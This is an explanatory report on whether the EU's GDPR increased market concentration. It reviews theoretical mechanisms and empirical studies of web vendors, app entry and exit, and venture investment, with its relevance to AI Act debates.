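# Did the GDPR Concentrate Markets? The Evidence and Its Use in the Debate on AI Regulation

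## How a privacy law could favour large firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), or GDPR, governs what organisations may do with information about people. Many supporters hoped it would weaken the companies that profit most from such information, especially Google and Facebook, but some economists now think it strengthened them. Critics of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, now cite the GDPR as a warning, while defenders of the Act dispute the evidence or the comparison.

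*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, a review of 31 empirical studies, cites opposing predictions from 2018. A press report described the law as "a chance to flip the economics of the industry", while others warned that it would entrench the largest companies. Asked whether the big companies would gain market share, Věra Jourová, the European commissioner responsible, answered, "I don't believe [the GDPR] will have such a consequence". In *Do our Privacy Laws Strengthen the Already Strong?*, the competition lawyer Michal Gal (2021) quotes her answer as a mistake.

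### What the GDPR requires

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and gave organisations two years to prepare. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018. The law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, including online identifiers such as those in cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. It applies to firms in the EU and to firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

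Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis before it collects, stores or shares personal data. The law lists six, of which three matter for most companies, according to Garrett Johnson's literature survey, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*. An online shop can rely on its contract with a customer to use the delivery address. It can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests", if it weighs them against the customer's privacy and documents the result. Otherwise it usually needs consent, and the standard is high. The customer must take a clear affirmative step, know which outside companies will receive the data, and be able to withdraw consent as easily as give it.

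A firm may hold only the data its purpose requires, whatever its legal basis for using the data. This principle is known as data minimisation. People can see their data, correct or delete it, object to its use and take it to another provider. Firms must answer these requests on time, assess their own processing and report data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours.

The maximum fine for serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, €20 million is the higher figure, so the maximum fine can be many times larger relative to turnover for a small firm than for a large one. In practice, most of the 1,279 public fines that Johnson counts up to September 2022 were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

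The GDPR's text may soon change. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the data protection rules. Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states would keep the existing definition of personal data. The changes are not yet law, and the studies all concern the GDPR as it stood from 2018.

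### Four ways to favour the large

It was reasonable to expect the GDPR to weaken large firms instead. If more data makes a better product, limiting data should do the most harm to the firms that hold the most, and a right to move personal data to a rival should make it easier for customers to leave them. The argument that the law favours large firms relies on four mechanisms, which can operate together but have different observable effects.

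Compliance costs are the simplest way a privacy law could favour large firms. A legal opinion, a consent tool and a procedure for deletion requests cost a firm with ten thousand customers a large fraction of what they cost a firm with ten million. DataGrail, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the result, found in 2020 that 74% of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance. For a company with annual revenue of $2 million, $100,000 is 5% of revenue, compared with 0.005% for a company with $2 billion.

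Some of the cost grows with the firm, since a large company has more products and more users making requests. In a German survey that Johnson cites, larger firms seemed more likely than small ones to report that data protection complicated their innovation, which is hard to explain if the cost is purely fixed. If fixed costs are still the main factor, the law should hurt small firms in every industry that handles personal data. Some products should also never appear, because their expected revenue would not cover the cost of making them lawful.

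Less obviously, a consent rule can protect an established firm even if people trust all firms equally, as Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015) showed in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*. In the 2011 working version of the model, a generalist website already serves all of a consumer's interests at quality *g*. A specialist could enter, at a fixed cost *F*, and serve a fraction *s* of those interests at a higher quality *h*. Each site earns revenue in proportion to the share of the consumer's interests that it serves, at a rate *t* if it uses customer data (to target advertising, for instance) and at a lower rate *u* if it does not. Under the privacy rule, the consumer also bears the inconvenience of giving consent, *d*, for each site that uses their data. This inconvenience is the same for both sites and does not depend on how much data they take.

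Without the rule, both sites use data, the consumer visits both, and the specialist enters whenever *s* × *t* is greater than *F*. With the rule, the consumer puts up with the specialist's request only if the improvement it offers, *s* × (*h* − *g*), is worth more than *d*. Where it is not, the specialist must do without data and earn *s* × *u*. The rule therefore keeps a specialist out of the market when both of these conditions hold:

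*s* × (*h* − *g*) < *d*  and  *s* × *u* < *F* < *s* × *t*

In an invented example, the specialist covers a fifth of the consumer's interests at quality 12, while the generalist covers all of them at quality 10. The specialist's improvement is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the consumer, so a consent cost of 0.5 makes consenting to it not worthwhile. Consenting to the generalist is still worthwhile, because its service on the other four fifths is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If revenue rates are 10 with data and 5 without, the specialist can earn 2 with data and 1 without. If entry costs 1.5, the specialist enters before the rule but not after it, and the rule raises the generalist's revenue from 8 to 10.

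A specialist that charges its users can soften the effect by offering a discount to make up for the trouble of giving consent. A free website has no price to cut, so Campbell and colleagues expect the most harm on the advertising-funded internet. They suggest standard consent forms that are quick to understand, which would lower *d*.

Later papers, including Johnson's survey, cite this model for the idea that people consent more readily to large, familiar companies. The working version does not assume that. In it, the generalist wins because it offers more in return for one act of consent, and familiarity would be an extra advantage. A more serious doubt is whether *d* was large in practice. Most websites that sought consent in 2018 made it easy to click "OK" and laborious to refuse, and some loaded cookies before the visitor had answered. The model therefore fits the GDPR as written better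 than the GDPR as websites applied it in 2018. The model predicts fewer specialist entrants, especially among free services. If consent is what drives concentration, concentration should also rise more where websites ask for consent than where they do not.

Business customers may matter more than consumers. A typical website relies on web technology vendors for advertising, visitor measurement, hosting or social media tools, and many of these vendors receive data about its visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, suggest that a website worried about the law will cut its list of vendors and keep the large ones, because they offer either a better product or better compliance. The GDPR's rules on compensation also give the website a reason to prefer vendors with money. Where a website and its vendor are both responsible for damage from the same processing,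 each is liable to the victim for the whole amount. If the website pays, it must recover the vendor's share afterwards, which is easier if the vendor can afford it. Gal adds that unlawfully collected data can contaminate any dataset it is added to, which makes an unknown supplier even riskier.

This mechanism doesn't depend on consumers' decisions, so its effects could come quickly, around the enforcement deadline. They should be strongest among vendors that handle personal data and should appear whether or not a website asks for consent. Studies of web vendors found a rise in concentration just after the deadline. But a website that keeps Google because its lawyers feel safer looks the same in the data as one that keeps Google because the product is better, and the two cases have different implications for policy.

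A privacy law also favours firms that hold their own customer data, because it makes other people's data harder to use. Gal and Aviv (2020) argue in *The Competitive Effects of the GDPR* that the GDPR limits both data sharing between firms and competition in data markets. A company with a popular search engine or social network can ask its users for consent directly, while a small advertising firm that has no contact with those users depends on a website to ask for it. This advantage depends more on access to customers than on size, so a mid-sized retailer with loyal shoppers should do better than a large data broker. Data-sharing deals should become less common, and companies that can both collect and use data themselves should gain business.

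How much the GDPR favours large firms depends on enforcement. The law also restricts what a company may do internally with data that it collected for another purpose, and a regulator that applied this restriction strictly to the largest platforms would reduce their advantage. Critics who blame the GDPR for concentration do not necessarily want to weaken it. Geradin, Karanikioti and Katsifis (2020) argue in *GDPR Myopia* that it favoured large platforms in advertising technology, but they still want regulators to maintain or even raise its level of protection.

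### What counts as concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. Squaring gives large shares more weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero.

Suppose that four vendors have 40, 30, 20 and 10 links to websites. There are 100 links in all, so these are also their percentage shares, and the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Websites then cut back, leaving the vendors with 38, 24, 12 and 6 links. Their shares of the remaining 80 are 47.5%, 30%, 15% and 7.5%, and the HHI is about 3,438. Every vendor has lost business, but concentration has risen because the largest lost only 5% of its links while the two smallest each lost 40%. If all four had lost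 20%, the HHI would have stayed at 3,000.

A rise in the HHI does not show that the leading firm grew or raised its prices. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg state that they observe the structure of the vendor market, not the conduct of the firms in it.

People who say that the GDPR hurt competition may be referring to concentration, entry, investment or profit, and evidence on one of these is weak evidence on the others. Entry, the arrival of new firms or products, can collapse without changing the HHI if the missing newcomers would have stayed small. Investment depends on what financiers expect, and it can fall in Europe because the money went to America. A large company's profit can fall even as its market share rises, since compliance costs money and having less data may reduce revenue.

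### Why the GDPR is hard to study

Researchers usually estimate the law's effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by the law with the change over the same period in an unaffected control group. If app launches fell by 20% in Europe and by 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 15 percentage points, assuming that launches would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both places.

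Johnson's survey explains why studies of the GDPR rarely have a clean control group. The law took effect in all EU countries at once, so any other shock specific to Europe after May 2018 would look like an effect of the law. It also applied to foreign firms with European customers, and some international companies adopted their new privacy practices worldwide because one system is cheaper than two. The comparison understates the harm if the law also depressed the control group, and overstates it if the law drove business out of Europe into the control group.

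Researchers have found partial ways round this. Some compare websites' traffic with the same sites' traffic a year earlier. Others compare industries that sell more to Europe with those that sell less, or test whether effects were larger in countries where firms in a 2008 survey had called their data regulator strict (Germany and Sweden) than where they had called it lax (Bulgaria and Greece). Timing is also a problem, because most studies treat May 2018 as the start. Firms that prepared in 2017 had already changed by then, while many others were late, and in surveys a majority admitted that they did not yet comply that month.

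Some firms had commercial reasons to delay compliance. Advertisers pay roughly double when an advertisement comes with an identifier that follows the user from site to site, and for some websites full compliance might have cost more than the maximum fine. Enforcement was also weak. The European Commission conceded in 2019 that enforcement had fallen short, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities reported that they lacked resources, and regulators fined no one over website tracking until the end of 2020. The studies therefore measure the effects of a law that many firms only partly obeyed. A small or short-lived effect may mean that the rules were harmless, or only that they were not yet being applied in practice.

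The law also changed what researchers can see, because visitors who refuse consent may be missing from the records on which a study relies. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver had this problem with data from Adobe Analytics, a service that websites use to count visits and sales. Recorded page views and revenue from European users fell by about 12% after the GDPR, but part of the fall came from visits that still took place and were no longer recorded. They could not separate this part exactly from the real loss, so they calculated bounds, which put the real loss at a minimum of about 0.5%.

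## What happened to the companies that supply websites

A website's choice of vendors is easier to observe than the behaviour of its visitors. When a page loads, the visitor's browser contacts the servers of each vendor the page uses, and software can record those contacts. The most direct measurement of concentration after the GDPR uses such records and comes from *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), the journal version of their 2022 paper.

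Johnson and colleagues started from the 2,000 most visited sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. After removing duplicates and sites that never loaded, they had 27,303 sites. A program opened each home page 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018, through a connection that made it look like a user in France. Only the first scan, on 23 and 24 May, came before enforcement. The program never clicked on a consent notice. They then matched the servers that the pages contacted to vendors, using an existing database that sorts many of them into nine categories such as advertising and hosting.

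Each pairing of a site with a vendor counts as one link, and a vendor's market share is its share of all links. A link from a local newspaper counts as much as one from a global shopping site, and revenue does not affect the calculation.

### The first week

The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline. Vendor use fell in every category except privacy compliance tools, and it fell most in advertising, where the average site went from 4.4 vendors to 3.3.

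The largest vendors lost proportionally less, so concentration rose. The HHI increased 17% for the whole market, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising, from 348 to 436. The four categories in the table cover 94% of the links that the database could classify.

| Market | HHI before | HHI after one week | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
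| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| All vendors except Google and Facebook | 46.0 | 43.2 | −6.2% | +0.7% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase in concentration. Google's services grew from 28.8% to 31.9% of links, and Facebook grew from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, the HHI fell. This fits poorly with the theory that fixed compliance costs drove the change, because if they had, mid-sized vendors should also have gained on small ones.

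Even Google and Facebook lost customers. Google Analytics, which counts visitors, fell from 78.3% of sites to 72.0%, and Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. But when a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Sites that dropped either Facebook or another social media vendor after using both kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. These rates are very high, but Johnson and colleagues scanned the sites only once before the deadline, so they have no rates from an ordinary week for comparison, and websites may always have been slow to drop Google.

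Concentration did not always rise when websites cut vendors. In the small market for "native" advertisements, which imitate the articles around them, the leading vendor, Taboola, lost most of its 23 contests and the HHI fell by 4.8%.

### Why websites kept the largest vendors

The cuts came from websites dropping vendors rather than from vendors leaving the EU. Departures would have looked much the same in the data, and several mobile advertising firms, including Verve and Drawbridge, had said they would leave because of the GDPR. But the largest vendor to disappear from the sample that week had served only 78 sites.

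The websites seem to have chosen vendors with legal risk in mind. Among vendors that probably handle personal data, the HHI rose by 19.3%, compared with 5.6% among other vendors. Johnson and colleagues class a vendor as handling personal data if it uses cookies or its service needs to tell visitors apart.

Johnson and colleagues also tested whether visitors' consent choices caused the rise in concentration. About 14% of the sites had a tool that displays a cookie notice or asks for consent. The HHI rose by 25 points both on those sites and on the others, an increase of 19.8% and 16.5% respectively. Since concentration rose almost as much on sites without such a tool, they conclude that the websites' choice of suppliers drove the increase and that visitors' choices had little to do with it.

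This is good evidence about consent as websites practised it in 2018, but weaker evidence about consent as the law describes it. Johnson and colleagues cite an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular EU sites, which found none that named its vendors on the first consent screen, so visitors had little chance to prefer a familiar name. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker's model is also about whether new specialist websites enter the market, which a count of vendors on existing websites can't test.

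It is also unclear whether Google and Facebook were easier to use lawfully than other vendors. In 2018 neither had joined the advertising industry's common system for passing on visitors' consent choices, so websites had to send each of them a separate signal, but they kept using both. However, Google brought several other advertising vendors under its own contracts and took on part of the compliance work.

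### The rebound by December 2018

By early December the average site used as many vendors as it had in May, and the overall HHI was only 0.6% above its starting level. Among vendors that probably handle personal data, where the rise had been steepest, the HHI was 0.2% below its starting level. Advertising was the main exception. Sites still used 6.3% fewer advertising vendors than before the GDPR, and the HHI for advertising was still 6.3% higher.

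These results deserve as much weight as those from the first week, but don't always get it. In the introduction to the later survey of GDPR research, Johnson calls the fall in vendor use "short-lived", but lists the rise in vendor concentration among the harms to competition without calling it short-lived.

Websites cut links to vendors in May, and only a third of the links cut in the first week had returned by December. The recovery came mainly from websites adding vendors that were already in the market but that they had not used before.

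One of several explanations Johnson and colleagues consider is that websites dropped too many vendors out of fear, then relaxed when no fines came. The evidence for this is only indirect. Vendor use was lower when and where more people searched Google for the GDPR, which might reflect how likely a complaint seemed.

The industry may also have come to treat compliance as posting a consent notice and then adding vendors freely. The share of sites using consent and notice tools grew from 9.5% to 17.1%, but Johnson and colleagues estimate that this explains only about 1.4% of the rebound. Vendors' cookies also came back for visitors who had not consented, which does not fit the idea that websites had paused until they learned to comply.

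A third possibility is that the market was growing. Vendor use had risen by about 6% in the year before the GDPR, and half a year of growth at that rate would account for about a fifth of the rebound, leaving most of it without a measured cause. If the market did keep growing at that rate, the average in December would have been about 15 without the law instead of 14.6, so the law was still holding vendor use down slightly.

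The growth of the market is also why Johnson and colleagues trust the one-week figures more. Without a clean control group, they must compare the same websites before and after the law took effect. Little else can change in a week, but over 27 weeks the effect of the law is hard to separate from the effects of new products and changing needs. Separate data for March to May 2018 show no sign that websites had cut vendors before the law took effect, so the baseline is probably sound.

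As another check, the researchers scanned the sites in August as both a French and an American user. The American user saw 1.4 more vendors per site on average, a difference that is hard to explain without the GDPR. Still, the most trustworthy figure comes from a week of general alarm, before competing vendors had time to respond with better products or lower prices.

Two later episodes support the weak-enforcement explanation. In autumn 2020 many websites adopted a new version of the industry's consent system and had to review their vendor lists. Between 10 August and 31 October vendor use fell by 7% and the HHI rose by 24 points, from 162. The French regulator, CNIL, then gave websites until 1 April 2021 to obtain explicit consent before loading cookies. In the four weeks around that date vendor use fell by a little under 4% and the HHI rose by 11 points, from 179.

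That put the index at about 190, higher than in the week after the GDPR, though the two readings are more than two years apart and other things changed in between. The scanning program never gives consent, so a website that had begun to wait for consent, as CNIL demanded, would appear to have fewer vendors even if it had dropped none. Johnson and colleagues checked for this in 2018 and found that it hardly mattered, because websites were not waiting, but it may have mattered a good deal by 2021.

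### How much a 17% rise means

An HHI of 146 is equivalent to 68 vendors of equal size, and an HHI of 171 to 58. Neither market looks concentrated. Under the American merger guidelines of 2010, a market was highly concentrated above 2,500, and a rise of 100 points was a reason for scrutiny. The overall rise was 25 points. Percentages can mislead because a small absolute change looks large when the starting level is low. The HHI rose by 239 points in audience measurement and 88 in advertising, but the percentage increase in audience measurement was less than a quarter as large.

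The level is low partly because the study defines the market broadly. A company that supplies fonts does not compete with one that sells advertising space, but the study counts both in one market when it calculates the overall figure. Even the advertising category combines exchanges with the separate platforms that serve buyers and sellers.

Websites' use of several vendors at once lowers the HHI further. Google's advertising platform was on 62.8% of sites but had only 14.5% of advertising links, because the average site used more than four advertising vendors. Johnson and colleagues also calculated the HHI by giving each website one vote, split equally among its vendors. On that measure, the HHI for advertising rose 14.6%, from 2,371 to 2,717, which is a smaller increase from a much higher starting level.

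The study also treats Google's main services as separate vendors. If they counted as one company, Google's share alone would contribute 28.8² ≈ 829 points before the GDPR and 31.9² ≈ 1,018 after it. The increase would then be nearly 190 points instead of 25. These choices almost entirely determine the absolute level of concentration, but they don't change the direction of the result. Across the alternatives Johnson and colleagues tried, concentration in the whole market rose by between 17% and 22%.

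Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so the study gives no evidence that websites or advertisers paid more.

### The same change seen from California

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that records websites' contacts with outside servers about every two weeks. The full year of data before the deadline shows the trend that the GDPR interrupted, which a single earlier scan could not. Vendor use had been rising, dropped at the deadline, and then began rising again. Piracy sites, which have less reason to obey a privacy law because they already operate in a legal grey area, showed no significant drop, so a technical change across the whole web is an unlikely cause.

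They too found that concentration rose and that Google was the reason, but their estimate is much smaller. The HHI rose 16 points, or 1.7%, from 951, and Google's share grew by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Without Google, there was no detectable increase. The higher starting level comes from treating all of Google's services as one company.

The smaller increase is probably due more to the location of the archive's computers. They are in California, so they record what an American visitor would receive. In August 2018 Johnson and colleagues found that websites with mostly European audiences had cut vendors for a French visitor but not for an American one. Peukert and colleagues therefore measure only the changes that websites applied worldwide, and their 1.7% figure probably understates the effect in Europe.

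Their breakdown by service shows that Google gained market share in the services that depend most on personal data, which is consistent with the French scans. It gained 1.4 percentage points in analytics, from 39.4%, and 0.4 points in advertising, from 27.1%. It lost 1.1 points in video players and 0.4 points in content delivery, where it already had more than 70% of the market.

The two studies disagree about cookies. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in the number of vendors that set cookies, while Johnson and colleagues found that the number had recovered by the end of the year. Apple and Mozilla restricted tracking cookies in their browsers in autumn 2018, and Peukert and colleagues suspect that this contributed to a further fall near the end of their data.

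### Fewer people to track, but better data on each

A vendor benefits more from staying on a website if the data it collects there is good. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied this in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, using data from an online travel intermediary. After the GDPR, the company observed 12.5% fewer consumers but could track the remaining ones for longer. Their average value to advertisers rose, which made up for some of the loss. The news service MLex reported that cookies lasted 8% longer in its summary of the working paper, *Columbia, MIT economists find GDPR makes some consumers easier to track online* (2020).

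A person who regularly deletes cookies looks like a new visitor each time and leaves many short, misleading histories. If such people refuse tracking altogether, those histories disappear and the people who remain become easier to predict. Aridor and colleagues describe this as an effect that privacy-conscious consumers have on everyone else. A 12.5% loss of consumers therefore need not be a 12.5% loss of value, so a vendor that kept its customers lost less than the drop in consumers suggests. But the data come from one intermediary and don't show whether large vendors benefited more than small ones.

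### Studies that found no harm

Some of the evidence that defenders of the GDPR can cite is about different markets. *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on internet interconnection* (Zhuo and colleagues, 2021) found no effect on the connections between the networks that carry internet traffic. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the small share of that traffic that comes from web vendors. A website could drop half its advertising vendors without noticeably changing the traffic on any network, so the two results are compatible.

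Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2026), in *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?*, compared news and media websites in the EU with those in the United States. They found no difference in survival and no sign that EU sites were more likely to change how they earned money. EU sites collected data differently after the GDPR, but they kept producing content and attracting readers about as well as the American ones. This is direct evidence against the common prediction that publishers would produce less once they could track less, although some of the American sites may also have had to comply. The study does not test vendor concentration, because these publishers are the vendors' customers, and a newspaper that drops three small advertising firms and keeps Google can go on publishing as before.

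Miller, Schmitt and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, estimated the GDPR's effect on visits to 6,286 popular websites until the end of 2019, using non-EU users' visits to non-EU sites as the control group. After three months, weekly visits were about 5% lower than they would have been without the GDPR, and after 18 months they were about 10% lower. By 18 months, the smallest tenth of sites had lost 21.5% of their visits and the largest tenth had lost 9.0%, so Miller and colleagues infer that concentration among websites rose.

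The effect on website visits grew with time, unlike the effect on vendors. But an 18-month estimate depends heavily on the control group, and the visit numbers are estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb. About a quarter of the sites gained visits. The findings for news sites do not directly contradict the overall effect, since Miller and colleagues cover 24 industries and the effect varied widely between them.

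### Vendor shares after 2021

Johnson and colleagues' series ends in June 2021. More recent work describes who tracks people on the web but does not isolate the effect of the GDPR. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of web tracking research, cites earlier studies to say that the law may have increased concentration, and adds that the overall structure of the tracking industry has hardly changed. In *Exposed* (2025), a study of individual browsing histories, Google tracked a larger share of a person's browsing than any other organisation did for 99.6% of the sample. This measures Google's dominance at one time, and Google was also dominant before 2018.

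*An Empirical Inquiry into Surveillance Capitalism* (2025) follows the largest technology companies' trackers over several years. Google remains the clear leader, but Facebook's reach across websites has declined steadily. If the GDPR entrenched both companies in May 2018, the effect did not last for Facebook, at least by this measure.

The same study found that the amount of data passing through the trackers of all five companies began to fall towards zero in May 2024. It links this to Google's changes to its Chrome browser and to a shift in how tracking works, since the companies are unlikely to have all chosen to cut back at the same time. If tracking now relies less on contacts that a scanner can record, a repeat of the 2018 study would miss part of the market.

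## App exits, venture investment and company profits

Studies of apps, start-up funding and company profits measure entry, investment and earnings, so they provide only indirect evidence about concentration. But some of them examine whether the GDPR kept new products and companies from appearing at all, a question the vendor studies leave open.

### New and departing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the Android app store, from July 2016 to October 2019. Each quarter they looked up every app on their list and added any new ones Google suggested as similar. The number of available apps rose from 2.1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2017, then fell by about a third within a year. An average of about 100,000 apps had disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter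 of 2018.

Entry is harder to measure because the researchers often discovered an app only some months after its launch, so their data undercount new apps in the latest quarters. They corrected for this by comparing apps discovered equally soon after launch. For example, they compared apps found within one quarter of launch in 2018 only with apps found within one quarter of launch in 2017. With this correction, entry fell by 47.2% after the GDPR.

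The exits had little effect on users because the apps that left, about a third of the total, had only 3.3% of total usage on average. If the remaining apps had gained that usage in proportion to their size, the HHI would have risen by about 7%.

The harm that Janßen and colleagues estimate comes instead from the missing new apps. The data suggest that developers could hardly predict which apps would succeed, so the GDPR reduced the number of future hits almost as much as the number of new apps. If developers had been able to predict success, the GDPR would have deterred only unpromising apps, and users would hardly have noticed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%. New apps' usage, estimated from the number of user ratings and adjusted for growth in Android users, fell by 45.3%, almost as much as entry.

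To calculate the resulting loss to consumers, they estimated a model in which each user chooses one of the available apps or takes no new app. The loss depends on how easily one app can replace another. They measured this with a number σ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that apps are perfect substitutes, and estimated it at 0.36. They then randomly deleted 47.2% of the apps available in mid-2017 and calculated the loss of consumer surplus, which is the value users get from apps beyond what they pay for them. The average loss over 500 random deletions was 32%.

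A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. As long as most users take no new app, surplus in this model grows approximately with the number of apps raised to the power 1 − σ. With 52.8% of the apps left:

0.528^(1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.66

This is a loss of about a third.

The 32% loss is a forecast for the distant future, when every app on the store dates from the years of lower entry. It also assumes that apps are deleted at random. The number of successful apps fell by slightly less than total entry, so developers must have some ability to predict success. When Janßen and colleagues allow for this, the loss falls to 17.5%. If apps are closer substitutes than they estimate, with σ at 0.75, the loss under random deletion is only about 13%.

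Janßen and colleagues also compare the loss with the gain in privacy. The share of new apps asking for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% before the GDPR to about 44% afterwards. Using other researchers' estimates, they value this improvement at between $1.13 and $11.25 per user per year, against a loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps. But the $28.74 depends on an estimate of how users respond to price, in a market where 94% of apps are free to download, and they say they do not rely heavily on it. If the true surplus was less than 28% of their estimate, there were too many apps before the GDPR, in the sense that the last ones cost more to develop than they were worth.

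### Google's removal of old apps

Kollnig and Binns, of the University of Oxford, replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. Over ten years, Google Play had accumulated abandoned apps and copies of popular ones, and Google had begun to remove them.

The timing supports the view that Google caused some of the decline. On 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, the number of apps on Google Play fell by 116,654 in a single day. It fell by another half a million by the end of April, held steady for about a month, and then fell by a further 750,000 between 19 May and October. Tens of thousands of developers are unlikely to have picked the same day to withdraw their apps, so Google seems to have caused at least the March drop.

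Janßen and colleagues had ruled out Google's policies because of their dates. Google had told developers to add a privacy policy by March 2017 or risk removal, which was more than a year too early to explain the fall in apps. Kollnig and Binns answer that the number of apps did not fall in 2017, so Google must have carried out the threat in 2018. They also point to a minimum technical standard for apps that Google announced in December 2017. This explanation fits less well, because one of the pages they cite dates the requirement to late 2018, after most of the fall.

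Some of the evidence that Janßen and colleagues use to attribute app exits to the GDPR is equally consistent with a purge by Google. Apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions were almost twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), and apps that left had received fewer updates. Google's privacy rules would have removed many of the intrusive apps, and a clear-out of old software would have removed the neglected ones.

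Comparing apps by developer location also does not establish whether the GDPR caused the exits. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left, while the share for developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected the whole world and left them without a control group. Johnson describes the same difficulty for GDPR research generally. But a purge of the whole store would produce the same pattern, and a worldwide exodus over a European law would be surprising because Europe accounted for less than 18% of Google Play's revenue.

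Kollnig and Binns propose Apple's App Store as the control group, because developers who sell to Europeans face the GDPR there too, but Google's removal of apps from its own store does not affect it. The number of apps in Apple's store had been declining since 2016. It fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million between the second and third quarters of 2018 and by about a tenth over a longer period, far less than a third in either case.

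This objection is strong against the exit figure but much weaker against the entry figure. Janßen and colleagues also obtained launch dates for Apple's apps. Apple's and Google's stores each gained roughly 200,000 new apps a quarter until mid-2017, and by late 2018 launches had halved in both. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's improved review and search algorithms discouraged newcomers, but that would not explain the fall at Apple, whose launches they do not discuss. The halving is also consistent with Apple's fairly stable total. In a store with two million apps, 100,000 fewer launches in a quarter reduce the total by only 5%.

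Still, the fall on both stores was not necessarily due to the GDPR. Entry began to fall before May 2018, which could mean that developers anticipated the law or that the app market was maturing. On Google Play it kept falling, to about 60,000 new apps a quarter in 2020. A lasting rise in costs should reduce entry to a new level and keep it there, so the further fall suggests that something else also reduced entry.

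The best direct evidence that the GDPR played a part is a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The answers don't give a share of all apps, because many developers have several and those who had left the business could not reply, but they show that the law drove out some apps and kept out others. The claim that it drove out a third of all apps is probably much too strong. The halving of entry is better established, but how much of it the GDPR caused is still uncertain.

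### Start-up funding in Europe and America

Venture capital, money invested in young companies in return for part ownership, is less direct evidence of concentration, since many funded companies fail and many others never compete with a large platform. The first estimate came months after the GDPR deadline, in Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), which compared weekly deals in EU countries with those in American states between July 2017 and September 2018. After the GDPR took effect, EU technology ventures made 17.6% fewer deals relative to American ones, and their average deal was 39.6% smaller.

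The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), looks beyond the first four months, using data from January 2014 to April 2019. The estimated fall in the number of deals rose to 26.1%, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and about 31% for more data-dependent ventures. The effect was largest in the first six months.

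The effect was larger for data-related ventures, which makes the GDPR a more likely cause than a general slump in Europe. It was also larger for young ventures. This fits the theory that compliance is hardest for newcomers, although investors may abandon young companies first in any period of uncertainty.

All these percentages measure Europe relative to the United States, so American growth can produce a "fall" even if Europe loses nothing. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of later work by the same group, charts the monthly number of deals by US investors. Between 2014 and the period after the GDPR, their deals in American ventures rose from about 200 to about 350, while their deals in EU ventures fell from around 80 to around 50. If the EU number had stayed at 80, a simple comparison of the two periods would still show a relative fall of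 43%, because growth at the American rate would have taken it to 140.

The fall in EU venture investment relative to America measures a real loss if European start-ups would have shared in the American boom without the GDPR, but not if the boom had purely American causes. In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found a similarly large fall when they compared the EU with other countries, including Canada, China, Israel and India, so American growth alone cannot explain it. They also found that first funding rounds, the closest measure of new companies getting started, fell by 17.8%.

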